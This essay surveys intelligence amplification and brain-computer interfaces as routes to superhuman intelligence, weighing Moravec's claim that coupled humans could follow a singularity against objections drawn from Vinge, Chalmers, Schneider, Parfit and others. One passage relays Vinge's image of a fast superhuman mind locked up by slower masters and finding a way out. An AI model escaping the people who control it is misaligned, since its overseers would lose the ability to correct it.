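# Brain-computer interfaces and close human-computer coupling as a route to superhuman intelligence

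## What the idea is and where it came from

Intelligence amplification (IA) means increasing a person's ability to think and solve problems by coupling them to computers. The connection may be an ordinary screen and keyboard or a direct link to the brain. In both cases the person still does part of the thinking, unlike in artificial intelligence (AI) in the usual sense, which is the attempt to build a mind that works on its own. Some advocates of IA also claim that if intelligence ever begins to grow very fast, only the people who grow along with the machines will be able to follow what is happening.

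The claim goes back to a conversation in 1982. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had used the word "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University, and the roboticist Hans Moravec talked to him about it. Vinge recalled the conversation in a March 2008 interview, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024). Moravec agreed with everything except the word. He said that a participant would find the transition smooth, and added, "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge was inclined to think that we could not understand beings smarter than us, much as a goldfish could not understand the interview. But he granted that this "may be a moot point" if people also become smarter during the transition.

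Vinge quoted Moravec from memory, 26 years after the event. He had given a shorter version with the same meaning in *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), in which someone riding the curve sees no singularity, while someone with only human intellect may find the transition "pretty unknowable". The gist is therefore probably right, but it is only a remark, made without evidence. Presumably Moravec thought that a mind which grows along with the change never meets a step too big for it.

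### The terms

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defines a singularity as the creation by technology of greater-than-human intelligence, together with the change that follows. For example, a program might design better computers than any engineer can, and the new computers might then design even better ones. Vinge considers superhuman intelligence essential to a singularity, and distinguishes his use of the word from an older one by the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have meant ordinary technical progress that keeps getting faster.

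In physics, an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from inside which no light escapes. Vinge uses the term for the point beyond which ordinary humans cannot understand what smarter beings do, just as a goldfish cannot understand what humans do.

A participant is a person whose own abilities grow through coupling with machines as machine intelligence grows. An outsider has no such link and keeps ordinary human abilities. Vinge told the interviewer Richard Marshall that if the singularity came through intelligence amplification (IA), you might wake up one morning with a proof of the Riemann Conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, and find it as obvious as balancing your chequebook had seemed a few weeks earlier. An outsider looking at the same proof would see only a page of symbols.

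Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, distinguished two speeds at which the change could happen. In a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, perhaps so gradually that people argue about when it began. In a hard takeoff, it takes a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", with no obvious warning. The spread of the internet resembles a soft takeoff. To illustrate a hard one, Vinge liked to use the Slammer worm, hostile software that by his recollection reached nearly every machine it could infect in about 20 minutes. A hard takeoff is a problem for Moravec's plan because nobody learns to use a new device well in four days, so he would have to be using one already when the takeoff began.

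Vinge also distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind but runs faster. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly; over some years of your own time, you would surely find a way out. A strongly superhuman mind differs in kind, which he illustrates with a dog: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" An outsider might hope to follow a weakly superhuman mind by reading its notes slowly, but this seems much less likely to work with a strongly superhuman one.

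Coupling is a continuous two-way exchange in which person and machine each affect what the other does next. A driver and a satellite navigator are loosely coupled. When the driver misses a turn, the device changes the route, and the driver acts on the new route. A driver with a paper map is not coupled to it, because the map stays the same whatever the driver does.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both, without using muscles or the ordinary senses. For example, a paralysed person can use one to move a cursor by trying to move a hand. TechTarget notes that most current systems send information from the brain to a computer, but some systems for people with impaired sight send it from a computer to the brain.

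A transparent interface is one that its user no longer notices, so that using it feels like thinking or acting directly. It need not involve the brain in any special way. A practised typist thinks of a word and the word appears. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) described an experiment on how well typists could recall the keyboard. According to Newsday, the researchers tested 100 people who typed 72 words a minute on average with 94 percent accuracy, then gave them a blank keyboard and 80 seconds to write in the letters. On average they placed about 15 correctly. Typists know where the keys are, but they seem to access that knowledge mainly by typing. *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010) found that typists who had to imagine the keyboard judged the direction from one key to another more slowly and less accurately than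 typists who could type the two letters first.

The typists use the keyboard superbly but cannot describe it, which is slightly uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to keep pace with improving machines by connecting to them. An interface can feel like part of the user's own mind without helping the user understand what the machine at the other end is doing.

The information rate measures how much gets through a channel, which transparency also does not show. It is the number of bits per second that the channel carries after allowing for errors, where a bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, explained the idea with a telephone call. He needs a plumber, knows only Brown and Green, and picks Green, which is a one-bit choice. His secretary must then find Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a 15.6-bit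 choice, because 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000.

Errors sharply reduce the rate at which a device conveys information. A device that sends one yes-or-no answer per second, with both answers equally likely, carries 1 bit per second if it is never wrong. If a share *p* of the answers is wrong at random, the rate falls to 1 − H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). With one answer in ten wrong, the rate is about 0.53 bits per second rather than 0.9, because the receiver cannot tell which answers are wrong. With half of them wrong, the rate is zero because the answers are no more informative than coin tosses.

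### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist with a mathematical bent, was after something bigger than plumbers. His own one-bit choice had set off a 15.6-bit choice by somebody else, and he thought a machine could do the secretary's part on a grand scale. He started from the limits of the human mind. Intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so it was no use waiting for another Archimedes to sort out the world's problems. The Romans, he wrote, might have tried to breed stronger slaves when they needed more muscle, but the real gain came from Watt's steam engine. A modern workman commands about ten thousand times the power of his own body. An "intelligence-amplifier" of the same ratio would give a thinker an IQ of a million. (IQ scores do not multiply like horsepower, so the figure is best read as a flourish.)

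Ashby's design rests on the idea that intelligence is selection. A noisy vacuum tube will eventually produce every possible answer, so the hard part is throwing out the wrong ones. The designer therefore states what a solution must achieve, and the machine tries random candidates until one meets the condition. Ashby's homeostat, a small working example, kept four needles steady at the centre of their dials. When someone upset its internal connections, it switched among some 300,000 random settings until the needles came to rest again. Ashby had supplied the settings without knowing which of them would work.

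In this scheme, the person picks the goal and gets back an answer, and may have no idea why it works. The person has no brain implant and doesn't even converse with the machine. By the definition used here, that is closer to AI than to intelligence amplification (IA). The man who named IA was describing the kind of machine that its later advocates wanted an alternative to.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a "very close coupling" between people and computers. He compared it to the relationship between the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect, which depends on the tree for food. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer would turn hypotheses into models, run them against data and plot the graphs. Computing at the time was far from this.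 Licklider asked readers to imagine directing a battle when they had to state their problem today, spend tomorrow with a programmer, and wait until next week for a 20-foot sheet of paper that only suggested something else to try.

Licklider's evidence that computers would help people think came from a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For example, when he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he needed several hours of calculation to make the numbers comparable, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He acknowledged that he was the only subject. The record supports the fairly modest claim that machines can take over the clerical work around thinking, but it does not show that the thinking itself would get any deeper.

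Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone" but argued that the time before then would be valuable. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much serious thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider figured this left about five years to build the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

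Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote the most complete of the early programmes, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). It treated the thinking person as one part of a system that also included language, tools, working methods and the training to use them. A change to one part could let the rest reorganise around it. His example was an imaginary writing machine with a stylus that could pick up old text and drop it into a new draft, as copy and paste does today. Engelbart expected it to change more than the speed of typing, since people who can rearrange a draft easily can follow more complicated trains of thought. Later in the report he tied a pencil to a brick, which made writing slow, sloppy and tiring, and asked what civilisation would look like if this were the best pencil anyone could make. Record-keeping would have taken a different form, and with it commerce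 and government, and long calculations would have required far more effort.

Engelbart adopted Ashby's term after first rejecting it. He wrote that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person, language, tools and method, and he was not trying to raise anyone's native intelligence. This raises a difficulty for Moravec, who expected things to be clear to *him*, because the system might grasp something that the person inside it does not. Engelbart would probably have resisted that conclusion. He thought the purpose of the machinery was to develop the person's own mental picture of a problem until the solution came. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) includes gaining comprehension in its definition of the project. Whether people do gain comprehension along with the answers is an empirical question.

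### Vinge's four routes

None of these three men made IA a road to superhuman intelligence in Vinge's sense. Vinge did that in 1993, in a paper for a NASA symposium, where he listed four ways in which the singularity might come about:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
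- Biology might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

In that paper he used the name IA for both networks and interfaces. In the later interview with Marshall he used it only for interfaces, listed the internet separately, and added a fifth route in which the world's embedded microprocessors "wake up" as a network.

Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He reasoned that extending a working general intelligence ought to be easier than working out what we are and then reproducing all of it in a machine.

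This is a sensible argument about where to start, but it does little to show how far one can get, and its strength depends on the kind of IA. Most of Vinge's proposals were quite ordinary, such as human-computer teams at chess tournaments and decision software that users guide as much as it informs them. He thought that even in 1993 a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. The argument holds up well for this kind of work, because the human half is finished and the tools improve every year. It is much weaker for direct links to the brain. Vinge himself wrote that adding a fast connection alongside the brain's existing paths would be "vastly more intractable" than tapping into one of those paths, such as the optic nerve.

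Vinge also wanted IA for a reason other than ease. In his 2005 talk, he suggested that it could let researchers keep up as events slid towards a runaway. It might not slow events down, but somebody would at least be thinking about what was happening.

People who have taken up the question since then hold roughly four positions. Moravec holds that participants would understand the change. Another position is that outsiders could understand it too, a possibility that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated with Vinge on an email list. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who talked with Vinge in the *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, represents those who think people can keep pace with machines by merging with them. Their opponents answer that the human part would hold the pair back. Vinge lent this view some support when he told Marshall that minds on non-biological hardware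 could probably be much faster and larger than ours. Measurements could help answer several of the questions that divide these camps: how many bits per second an interface can carry, how quickly a brain learns to use a new link, and whether people who work closely with machines understand more. The remaining question is who would get to take part.

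## The case that participants would understand the change

When Moravec told Vinge that he would ride the curve and find it clear, he gave no reasons. His own writings, and those of people who agree with him, suggest an argument along these lines:

1. Whether people can understand something depends on their own capacity as well as on the thing.
2. Coupling raises a participant's capacity about as fast as the world becomes harder to understand.
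3. A participant who understands one stage of the change, and whose capacity keeps up, can understand the next stage.
4. So a participant who understands the world at the start will understand it at every later stage, and never meets an event horizon.

This argument has the form of a proof by mathematical induction, in which a claim is true of the number 1, and is true of the next number whenever it is true of one number, so it is true of every positive whole number. The logic is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the premises or show that understanding every stage is less valuable than it seems.

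Vinge and Moravec agree that whether something can be understood depends on who is trying to understand it. In Vinge's example, a goldfish cannot follow an interview, but the people giving the interview find nothing mysterious in it. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) complained that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly" at ultra-intelligent machines that described their discoveries in baby-talk. He wanted to take part, which meant changing the human listeners.

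Moravec and Kurzweil accept the claim about pace, but Vinge accepted only part of it. He told Orban that people would probably benefit from amplification or biomedical improvements if the transition took a long time, which leaves open what happens if it doesn't. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) attributed the full claim to enthusiasts, who believe that to people who are getting smarter and smarter, the singularity "might be as transparent and navigable as past technological revolutions". He himself said only that people and their near-term enhancements were in a position to keep up with "early events".

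The claim that participants would understand the passage from one stage to the next has little support. It rests mainly on Vinge's recollection that Moravec used the word "smooth" and on a short story by Marc Stiegler.

### Waking up with a proof

In Vinge's best illustration, which he gave Marshall, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes to seem as obvious as a chequebook. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

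This governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number *x*. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the formula gives about 130 too many. If Riemann was right, the error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*.

Balancing a chequebook is obvious because you can check any line and see why the totals should agree. You start from the last balance, subtract the cheques, add the deposits, and compare the result with the bank's figure. If the totals disagree, you know what to look for, probably a cheque you forgot to record. To find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis obvious in this sense, you would have to see why the nontrivial zeros could not lie off the critical line, and you would notice if somebody slipped a bad line into the argument.

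Vinge's example illustrates well how understanding depends on the knower. The proof is the same as it would have been a month earlier, and only the reader has changed. Schooling changes people in a similar way, since most adults find long division boring even though it baffles most six-year-olds. Vinge's participant changes much more, and in only a few weeks.

If you go to bed without a proof and wake up with one, some part of the system presumably worked on it while you slept, most likely the computer. Perhaps weeks of coupling have made you able to understand the proof, and you would soon have found it yourself. Or perhaps the computer found it and delivered it together with a feeling of obviousness. You might not be able to tell these cases apart by introspection, but someone else could by asking you to put a step in different words or use the method on a similar problem. The typists who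 could not fill in a blank keyboard show that people can do something easily without explicit knowledge of how they do it. Experiments would have to determine whether this also happens to people who think with computers.

### Moravec's cable and other mergers

Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, hoped that coupling with computers through the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, would let people keep up. Surgeons had found that cutting it relieved some forms of epilepsy and seemed to leave patients almost unaffected. Moravec found this astonishing, because cutting the much thinner optic nerve leaves a person blind. Careful tests did reveal a deficit. A patient who read the word "brush" could pick out a brush with the right hand, but the left hand wandered from object to object, and sometimes the right hand reached over to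 help. The left half of the brain, which handles language and controls the right hand, could no longer pass the word to the right half.

Moravec concluded that each half can work alone and calls on the other when a task requires it. He then proposed the following procedure:

- Surgeons cut the callosum and run a cable from both severed ends to a computer.
- The computer passes the traffic between the halves and monitors it.
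- By monitoring, it learns to think as they do.
- After a while it inserts messages of its own and becomes part of the person's thinking.
- As the brain fades with age, the computer takes over the lost functions, until the mind is in the computer.

Seven years later, *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993), a magazine article that is partly fiction, replaced the cut with a fine comb that slides between the fibres. The comb has 100,000 tines, each with 100,000 connections. That makes ten billion connections for about half a billion fibres, or 20 per fibre. The patient, who is nearly 90 and dying, wears the computer as a helmet and finds he can remember the batting averages of every Mets catcher since 1960. Back at work, he can say which divisions of his company have underperformed, "and even why".

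The last detail matters most for Moravec's claim, and he and Pohl assume it. A helmet that stores the accounts could easily supply the figures. But to know why a division did badly, someone has to connect the figures with what they know about its products and managers, and it is unclear whether this would happen in the patient's brain or in the helmet. Moravec's own account of the callosum strengthens this worry. He supposed that even in an intact brain, each half can request information from the other but cannot demand it. A computer in the same position could hold a proof that the talking half of the brain knew nothing about.

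Pohl and Moravec admitted that the callosum does not directly reach the brainstem or the cerebellum, and that nobody knew how to join wires to nerves, whose signals are partly chemical. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* is better known for another route, in which a robot surgeon replaces the brain piece by piece with a computer simulation. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books granted that the case might be reasonable to someone who already accepted strong AI, but thought scientists knew too little about what the parts of the brain do for such extrapolations to be very convincing. The same objection applies to the cable, which depends on a computer interpreting all the signals that pass through it.

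*An Invasive Approach to High-Bandwidth Neural-Electronic Interfaces*, a piece of fiction written as a journal article by three invented researchers (Wyckoff, Kamar and Wright, 1971), shows how badly understanding could lag behind performance. The researchers put a comb into the callosum of a squirrel monkey and connect it to a chess program. The program picks a move, and the computer makes the monkey want the right piece as it would want fruit, so the monkey grabs it. In early trials the monkey kept knocking over the other pieces, so the researchers added a mild aversion to them, and the monkey now treats each move as a fruit that it must tease out of a thorn bush.

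Nobody did this experiment, but the story describes a coupling that greatly improves a monkey's performance without teaching it anything about chess. If the monkey could talk, it might well say that everything was perfectly clear. A human participant would be in a better position, because people can ask what they are doing and why. Still, the story shows that a participant's sense of clarity is weak evidence of understanding when the machine can influence what the participant feels. Pohl and Moravec's helmet, which they looked forward to using for simulated sex, could do that because it can overwhelm the normal signals on any fibre.

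Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", first published in 1989, gives a more sympathetic picture of gradual change. Its main character works with trees and flowers near Mount Rainier and starts a relationship with a man who works with computers. Headbands, nanobots (robots small enough to work inside the body), rejuvenation and immortality then enter her life one at a time. In *The Gentle Seduction*, a short note on the story, Leveau-Vallier (2016) describes how each breakthrough brings questions and worries until she tries it: "And then, it just didn't seem to matter". The publisher of Stiegler (1990), the collection that contains the story, calls technology a "gentle seducer". *The Gentle Romance*, Richard Ngo's more recent story about a man who goes from using an AI assistant to living in virtual reality, starts in a similar way, with the man wearing augmented-reality glasses for several months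 without switching on their built-in assistant.

Stiegler makes it easy to believe that a person could change a great deal in small steps without panicking at any of them. This is literary evidence for Moravec's "smooth", but it is poor evidence for his "clear", because a worry that stops mattering may have been answered or may simply have worn off. People get used to many things they don't understand. An opponent of the change could quote the same line as a warning.

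In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil expects that during the 2030s nanobots will connect computers in the cloud to the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of our abstract thinking. He thinks this merger will have increased human intelligence millions of times over by 2045. He treats the cloud as extra layers of the same cortex, so ideas produced there would feel like the user's own.

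If he is right about that, a participant's capacity would grow with the machines. But this depends on his assumption that the brain will treat the new layers as it treats the old ones, which restates the claim about pace. A person with access to a million times more computing power gains a million times more understanding only if the computing becomes the person's own understanding.

### Clear steps and an unclear whole

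Even if the coupling works and participants understand each stage from the one before, they may still fail to understand the change as a whole. Moravec himself retells a story that helps to explain why. A teacher asked the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, then a boy, to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss noticed that 1 + 100, 2 + 99, 3 + 98 and so on each make 101, and that there are 50 such pairs, so the answer is 5,050. A classmate who added the numbers one at a time would have reached the same answer and understood every addition. But the classmate would not have seen why the answer was right, and could not have found the sum up to 1,000 without going back to adding one number at a time.

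Moravec told the story to show that a long process can sometimes have a much shorter equivalent, but it also shows that a person can follow every step of a process and miss the point of it. The four-colour theorem is a harder case. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that worked through well over a thousand cases. A patient person could check any one of them, but nobody holds them all in mind at once, and many mathematicians felt they had learned from the proof that the theorem was true but not why.

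Vinge's favourite comparison for the singularity was the rise of humans among the animals, which he thought the animals could not have understood. Yet no generation of our ancestors differed much from its parents, and each mother could presumably understand her daughter. An early mammal in that line still could not have understood a modern human. A gradual change can therefore be understandable at each step, even if those present at the start could not have understood the result.

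A defender of Moravec can reasonably reply that the small mammal died, whereas a participant survives with a far larger mind and can look back over the whole path. Suppose each stage takes twice as much capacity to understand as the last, starting from 1 unit, and that understanding several stages takes the sum of their capacities. The first ten stages then take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 units, and the eleventh takes 1,024 by itself. So anyone who can understand the eleventh stage has about enough capacity to understand all the earlier ones, much as adults can usually make sense of what they did at the age of six.

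On the same assumptions, a participant at the first stage would need 1,024 times as much capacity to understand the eleventh. Participants would understand the stages behind them and perhaps the next one, but not those further ahead. This is less than Moravec seemed to promise, and it matters because people would have to decide whether to accept the first headband without understanding what the tenth would do.

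Moravec describes such a path in *After Life*, apparently without concern. A mind that has moved into a computer first speeds itself up a thousandfold. It now has time to research whether to catch a dropped object before it lands, and it gets bored, so it delays the onset of boredom. Its thoughts then become so involved that it needs more short-term memory, and it needs more long-term memory because a month of events now feels like a century. Each later change solves a problem created by an earlier one, and the person making it would know exactly why. Eventually, people copy useful memories and skills from each other because it would be foolish not to, and in the long run "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". If asked at the beginning, most people would probably want to consider that outcome before agreeing to it.

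### When growth outruns the coupling

The argument also fails if the world gets harder to understand faster than coupling can raise a participant's capacity. The phrase "about as fast" hides how demanding the condition is. Suppose the difficulty of following events doubles every year while coupling raises capacity by 90 percent a year, which sounds like keeping up. After ten years the difficulty has grown 1,024-fold and capacity about 613-fold. If participants can stretch to things twice as difficult as their capacity strictly allows, they lose the thread during the fourteenth year. Any constant shortfall in the rate of growth has the same effect sooner or later. (Nobody has a unit for the difficulty of understanding the world, so these figures only illustrate how a small gap compounds.)

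Participants would therefore need to match the growth of machines exactly, or that growth would have to level off before they fell too far behind. Levelling off is quite possible, and it would save Moravec's argument. But his clear view of the change would then depend as much on the growth slowing as on his ability to keep up with it.

A hard takeoff makes the problem much worse. If the same ten doublings happened within Vinge's hundred hours, difficulty would double every ten hours, and a participant would miss most of a doubling during each night's sleep. Nobody supposes that brains rewire themselves that fast, though how quickly they learn to use new links is a question for later. The interviewer in Orban remarked in 2008 that human adaptability is finite and that faster change is harder to keep up with. Vinge replied that the faster it happened, the more uncomfortable he was. He added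 that most of his friends who discussed the singularity thought a hard takeoff terribly unlikely, but he found it frightening and not so implausible.

The difference between weak and strong superhumanity could create a further difficulty even in a slow takeoff. If minds only got faster, as in weak superhumanity, a participant could follow them by getting faster too. But Vinge thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, in which minds differ in kind, as a human's does from a dog's. A change in kind might include a stage that can't be understood from the stage before, even with unlimited time to study it. It might also happen through many small changes, as it did in our own ancestry. Moravec's argument depends on the second possibility, and nobody knows which is more likely.

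One way for a participant to keep up even in a hard takeoff is to expand the machine part. Anyone already coupled to a computer could add processors to it in an afternoon, while the brain stayed as it was. Moravec leaned toward this approach anyway. In *After Life* he considered moving a human brain into a robot body and rejected the idea because it left untouched "our biggest handicap, the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain". He noted that neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, while the computer components of 1989 already switched billions of times.

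But if the brain stays the same while the whole system grows 1,024-fold, the brain ends up contributing about 0.1 percent of the system's capacity. The faster the takeoff, the more of the participant's understanding has to take place in the machine, and that understanding may no longer be the participant's own.

### Whether the one who understands is the one who joined

In his 2010 notes, Vinge paraphrased a division of labour suggested by the science-fiction writer David Brin. The computer would be a "neo-neocortex" that provides as much processing power as anyone wants, and the organic part would provide what people have always been good at, which is wanting things and setting goals. This arrangement is attractive for someone who wants to stay in charge but less so for someone who wants to understand. The person would want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, but the computer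 would be the one to grasp it. In *Mind Uploading*, a philosophical study of moving minds into computers, Chalmers (2014) expects that matching the speed and capacity of non-biological systems will probably mean giving up the biological core entirely.

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that someone who keeps replacing brain tissue with better chips may at some point cease to exist, leaving another being with the same memories. She mainly argues against the view that a person is a pattern of mental life that could run on any suitable hardware. She objects that a pattern can run on two machines at once, while one person cannot be two people. She also points out that enhancement changes the pattern, so anyone who holds the view has to explain which changes a person can survive. If she is right, the being who reaches the top of Moravec's curve may not be the person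 who started up it.

Moravec held the view she attacks. In 1986 he contrasted "body identity", which defines a person as a particular lump of matter, with "pattern identity", which defines a person as the process going on in that matter, and "the rest is mere jelly". He compared a person to the message "I am not jelly", which remains one message no matter how many books print it. On this view, there is no reason to mourn the brain, and nothing is lost if somebody instantly destroys one of two copies. But he added that copies left running diverge into different people, so destroying one after a year would be murder.

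This addition creates a problem for him. He allowed that a significant change to the wording, such as "I am not peanut butter", produces a second message. A mind that has multiplied its capacity a thousandfold has surely changed more than a copy that spent a year in another town. By his own standard, then, the enhanced being seems to be a different person from the original. He could answer, correctly, that ordinary people also change over a lifetime and we still count them as the same, but he would then be giving up the idea that an unchanged pattern is what makes them the same.

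The more common defence appeals to gradual replacement. Chalmers uses it first to argue that a mind in a computer would be conscious. In his thought experiment, a surgeon swaps your neurons one at a time for components that behave in exactly the same way. Your behaviour never changes, and you go on saying that you are conscious. If your consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a small part of one, would have ended a full mental life. If it faded gradually, you would at some point have lost, say, all colour from your vision while sincerely insisting that everything looked normal. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that you would stay conscious throughout.

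Many people find it natural to extend this argument to survival. They reason that nobody dies when a perfect substitute replaces one neuron, so nobody dies when the next is replaced, and so on until the whole brain has been replaced. Chalmers treats survival as a separate question from consciousness. An exact twin of yours would have the same kind of conscious states as you and still be somebody else, so having the same kind of conscious states is not enough to make the replacement you. He imagines that technicians have copied a man called Dave into a computer without harming his brain. It is natural to say that Dave is the man who walks out of the clinic and that the being in the computer, DigiDave, is a copy. If so, it is odd to say that Dave would have survived as DigiDave if the technicians had destroyed his brain.

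Pohl and Moravec's patient provides a similar test. Suppose the helmet has learned everything about him and somebody takes it off while his brain still works well. The man and the helmet both have his memories, and the helmet might object to being put away, but most people would say that the man is the patient. Pohl and Moravec say of the helmet, "It is you", and they may be right once the brain has gradually handed over its work and died. But they then have to explain why the brain's death should turn a copy into the original. One theory that Chalmers discusses gives the answer they want. It holds that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. Chalmers notes that some will dislike a theory on which your survival depends on whether something else happens to exist.

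Another limitation of gradual replacement is that Chalmers's argument requires each new part to do exactly what the old part did, while a participant in Moravec's sense wants parts that do more. The argument doesn't cover replacing a neuron with something a million times better, because your behaviour would change and you would certainly notice. A defender could split the process in two, first replacing the brain with an exact duplicate and then improving the duplicate. Moravec does roughly this when he sets the speed control to "slow" during the operation and turns it up afterwards. But the second step needs a separate defence, and Schneider's question about which changes a person can survive applies to it in full.

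The British philosopher Derek Parfit offers a way to set aside the question of whether the grown mind is strictly the same person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in survival is the psychological links between the earlier and later person, such as memories and intentions, rather than identity. He calls two people strongly connected if the number of direct links between them is at least half the number that normally hold from one day to the next. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. You are strongly connected to yourself yesterday, and yesterday's self to the self of the day before, and so on back to childhood, even though you may have very few direct links left to yourself at the age of four.

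Parfit's view greatly weakens Schneider's objection. If participants keep enough of their memories and aims from one stage to the next, they have what matters, whether or not a philosopher would call them the same person. But the view also creates a problem for Moravec. These connections come in degrees, and a long chain of strong ones can join two beings with almost nothing in common. The participant who starts out would have good reason to care about the being at the next stage, less reason to care about the one ten stages on, and might take little comfort from learning that the last of them understood everything.

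Vinge had the same doubt in 1993. He thought that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, since after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop, so it would have to grow. When it had become great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" The old self might survive whole, but only as a small part of something much larger. Vinge was writing about immortality, but the problem applies to understanding too. The grown mind may find the whole transition clear and still regard the person who started it as most of us regard a photograph of ourselves as a baby. It is also unclear where such a mind would end. Vinge wondered whether rules could distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Such a rule would favour counting Moravec's helmet as part of the self, since it connects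 through the callosum, which is about the widest channel a brain has. But it would also make any two people with a good enough link into one self. Moravec accepted as much in 1986, when he predicted that the concept of "you" would become fuzzy and give way to "larger, communal egos".

Chalmers has no settled view on these questions. He leans towards thinking that people would survive uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo it himself if it meant destroying his brain. It is easier to hesitate over uploading because it is an operation that a person can refuse. Stiegler's heroine decides only whether to try the next device, so she never has to decide whether to become something unrecognisable.

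## Whether outsiders could understand it too

The other half of the participant claim is that people who stay outside the change will be unable to follow it. Vinge argued for this mainly by analogy with animals. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection does, and natural selection has to test each answer on living bodies. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds to open a gap as wide as the one between us and the animals. In 2008 he told Orban that Paleolithic people would have seemed unnaturally quick to the local animals, because they could learn new ways to hunt, while nature needs many generations to produce a better hunter.

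Such a gap separates Vinge's goldfish from the two men in the interview. The goldfish cannot follow their conversation because it has no concept of a question, the future, or anything else they discussed.

Vinge argued that a dog's mind, even sped up to live through a thousand years, would gain no human insight. He added in passing that a cleverly rewired dog mind might do better, so on his view the dog is limited by how its mind works. If superhuman minds differ from ours as ours differ from dogs', extra speed or time will not help outsiders understand them either.

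The argument's weak point is its "if" clause. Goldfish and dogs are good evidence that some minds cannot understand some others, but much poorer evidence that a similar barrier exists above us. Unlike them, we can ask for an explanation, and that difference seems to matter here.

### Insects and forecasts

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. He was used to people doubting that machines could ever match humans, but he noticed that these critics objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

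In the email discussion that followed, the programmer Hal Finney questioned the common claim that a superhuman mind will be to us as we are to insects. Insects probably understand nothing at all, so it is no surprise that they don't understand humans. Finney thought it fairer to consider their working model of the world, which insects do have. A butterfly finds flowers, knows when it is hungry and keeps away from large animals. It avoids humans as it would any other large animal, and it is right to, since humans sometimes chase butterflies. Fleas, lice and cockroaches do well around humans. Finney concluded that we might predict some of the simpler things superhuman beings do without coming close to following their thoughts.

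This is a good answer to the claim that outsiders would know nothing, but it is less reassuring than it seems. A butterfly's rule works as long as humans behave like other large animals. It does not cover insecticide, which people invented for reasons no insect could represent. Such predictions hold until the stronger party finds a new way of doing things, which superhuman minds would presumably be good at.

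In his comment for Hanson's collection, the philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people use "singularity" for at least three separate claims, which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. They are, roughly, that progress becomes extremely fast, that minds far beyond ours appear, and that nobody can foresee what comes after. He was not at all sure that the third would hold even if the first two did. He thought it a very strong claim, because it means that we not only know little about the world after superintelligence but could not know more. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer the change, since they could not tell which actions would help.

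Bostrom considered some forecasts fairly safe. A superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light, and if there were several competing ones, some of their behavior should be predictable from economic theory. He also expected the values of the new minds to determine much of what the world became, and he expected people to choose those values unless they made a serious mistake. An outsider could therefore learn a lot by asking who is likely to build the first superintelligence and what they want. But he granted that the answers might be of limited use. Even if we knew that the new minds would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, we might be like goldfish, unable to work out what such a universe would look like or imagine how it would feel to live there.

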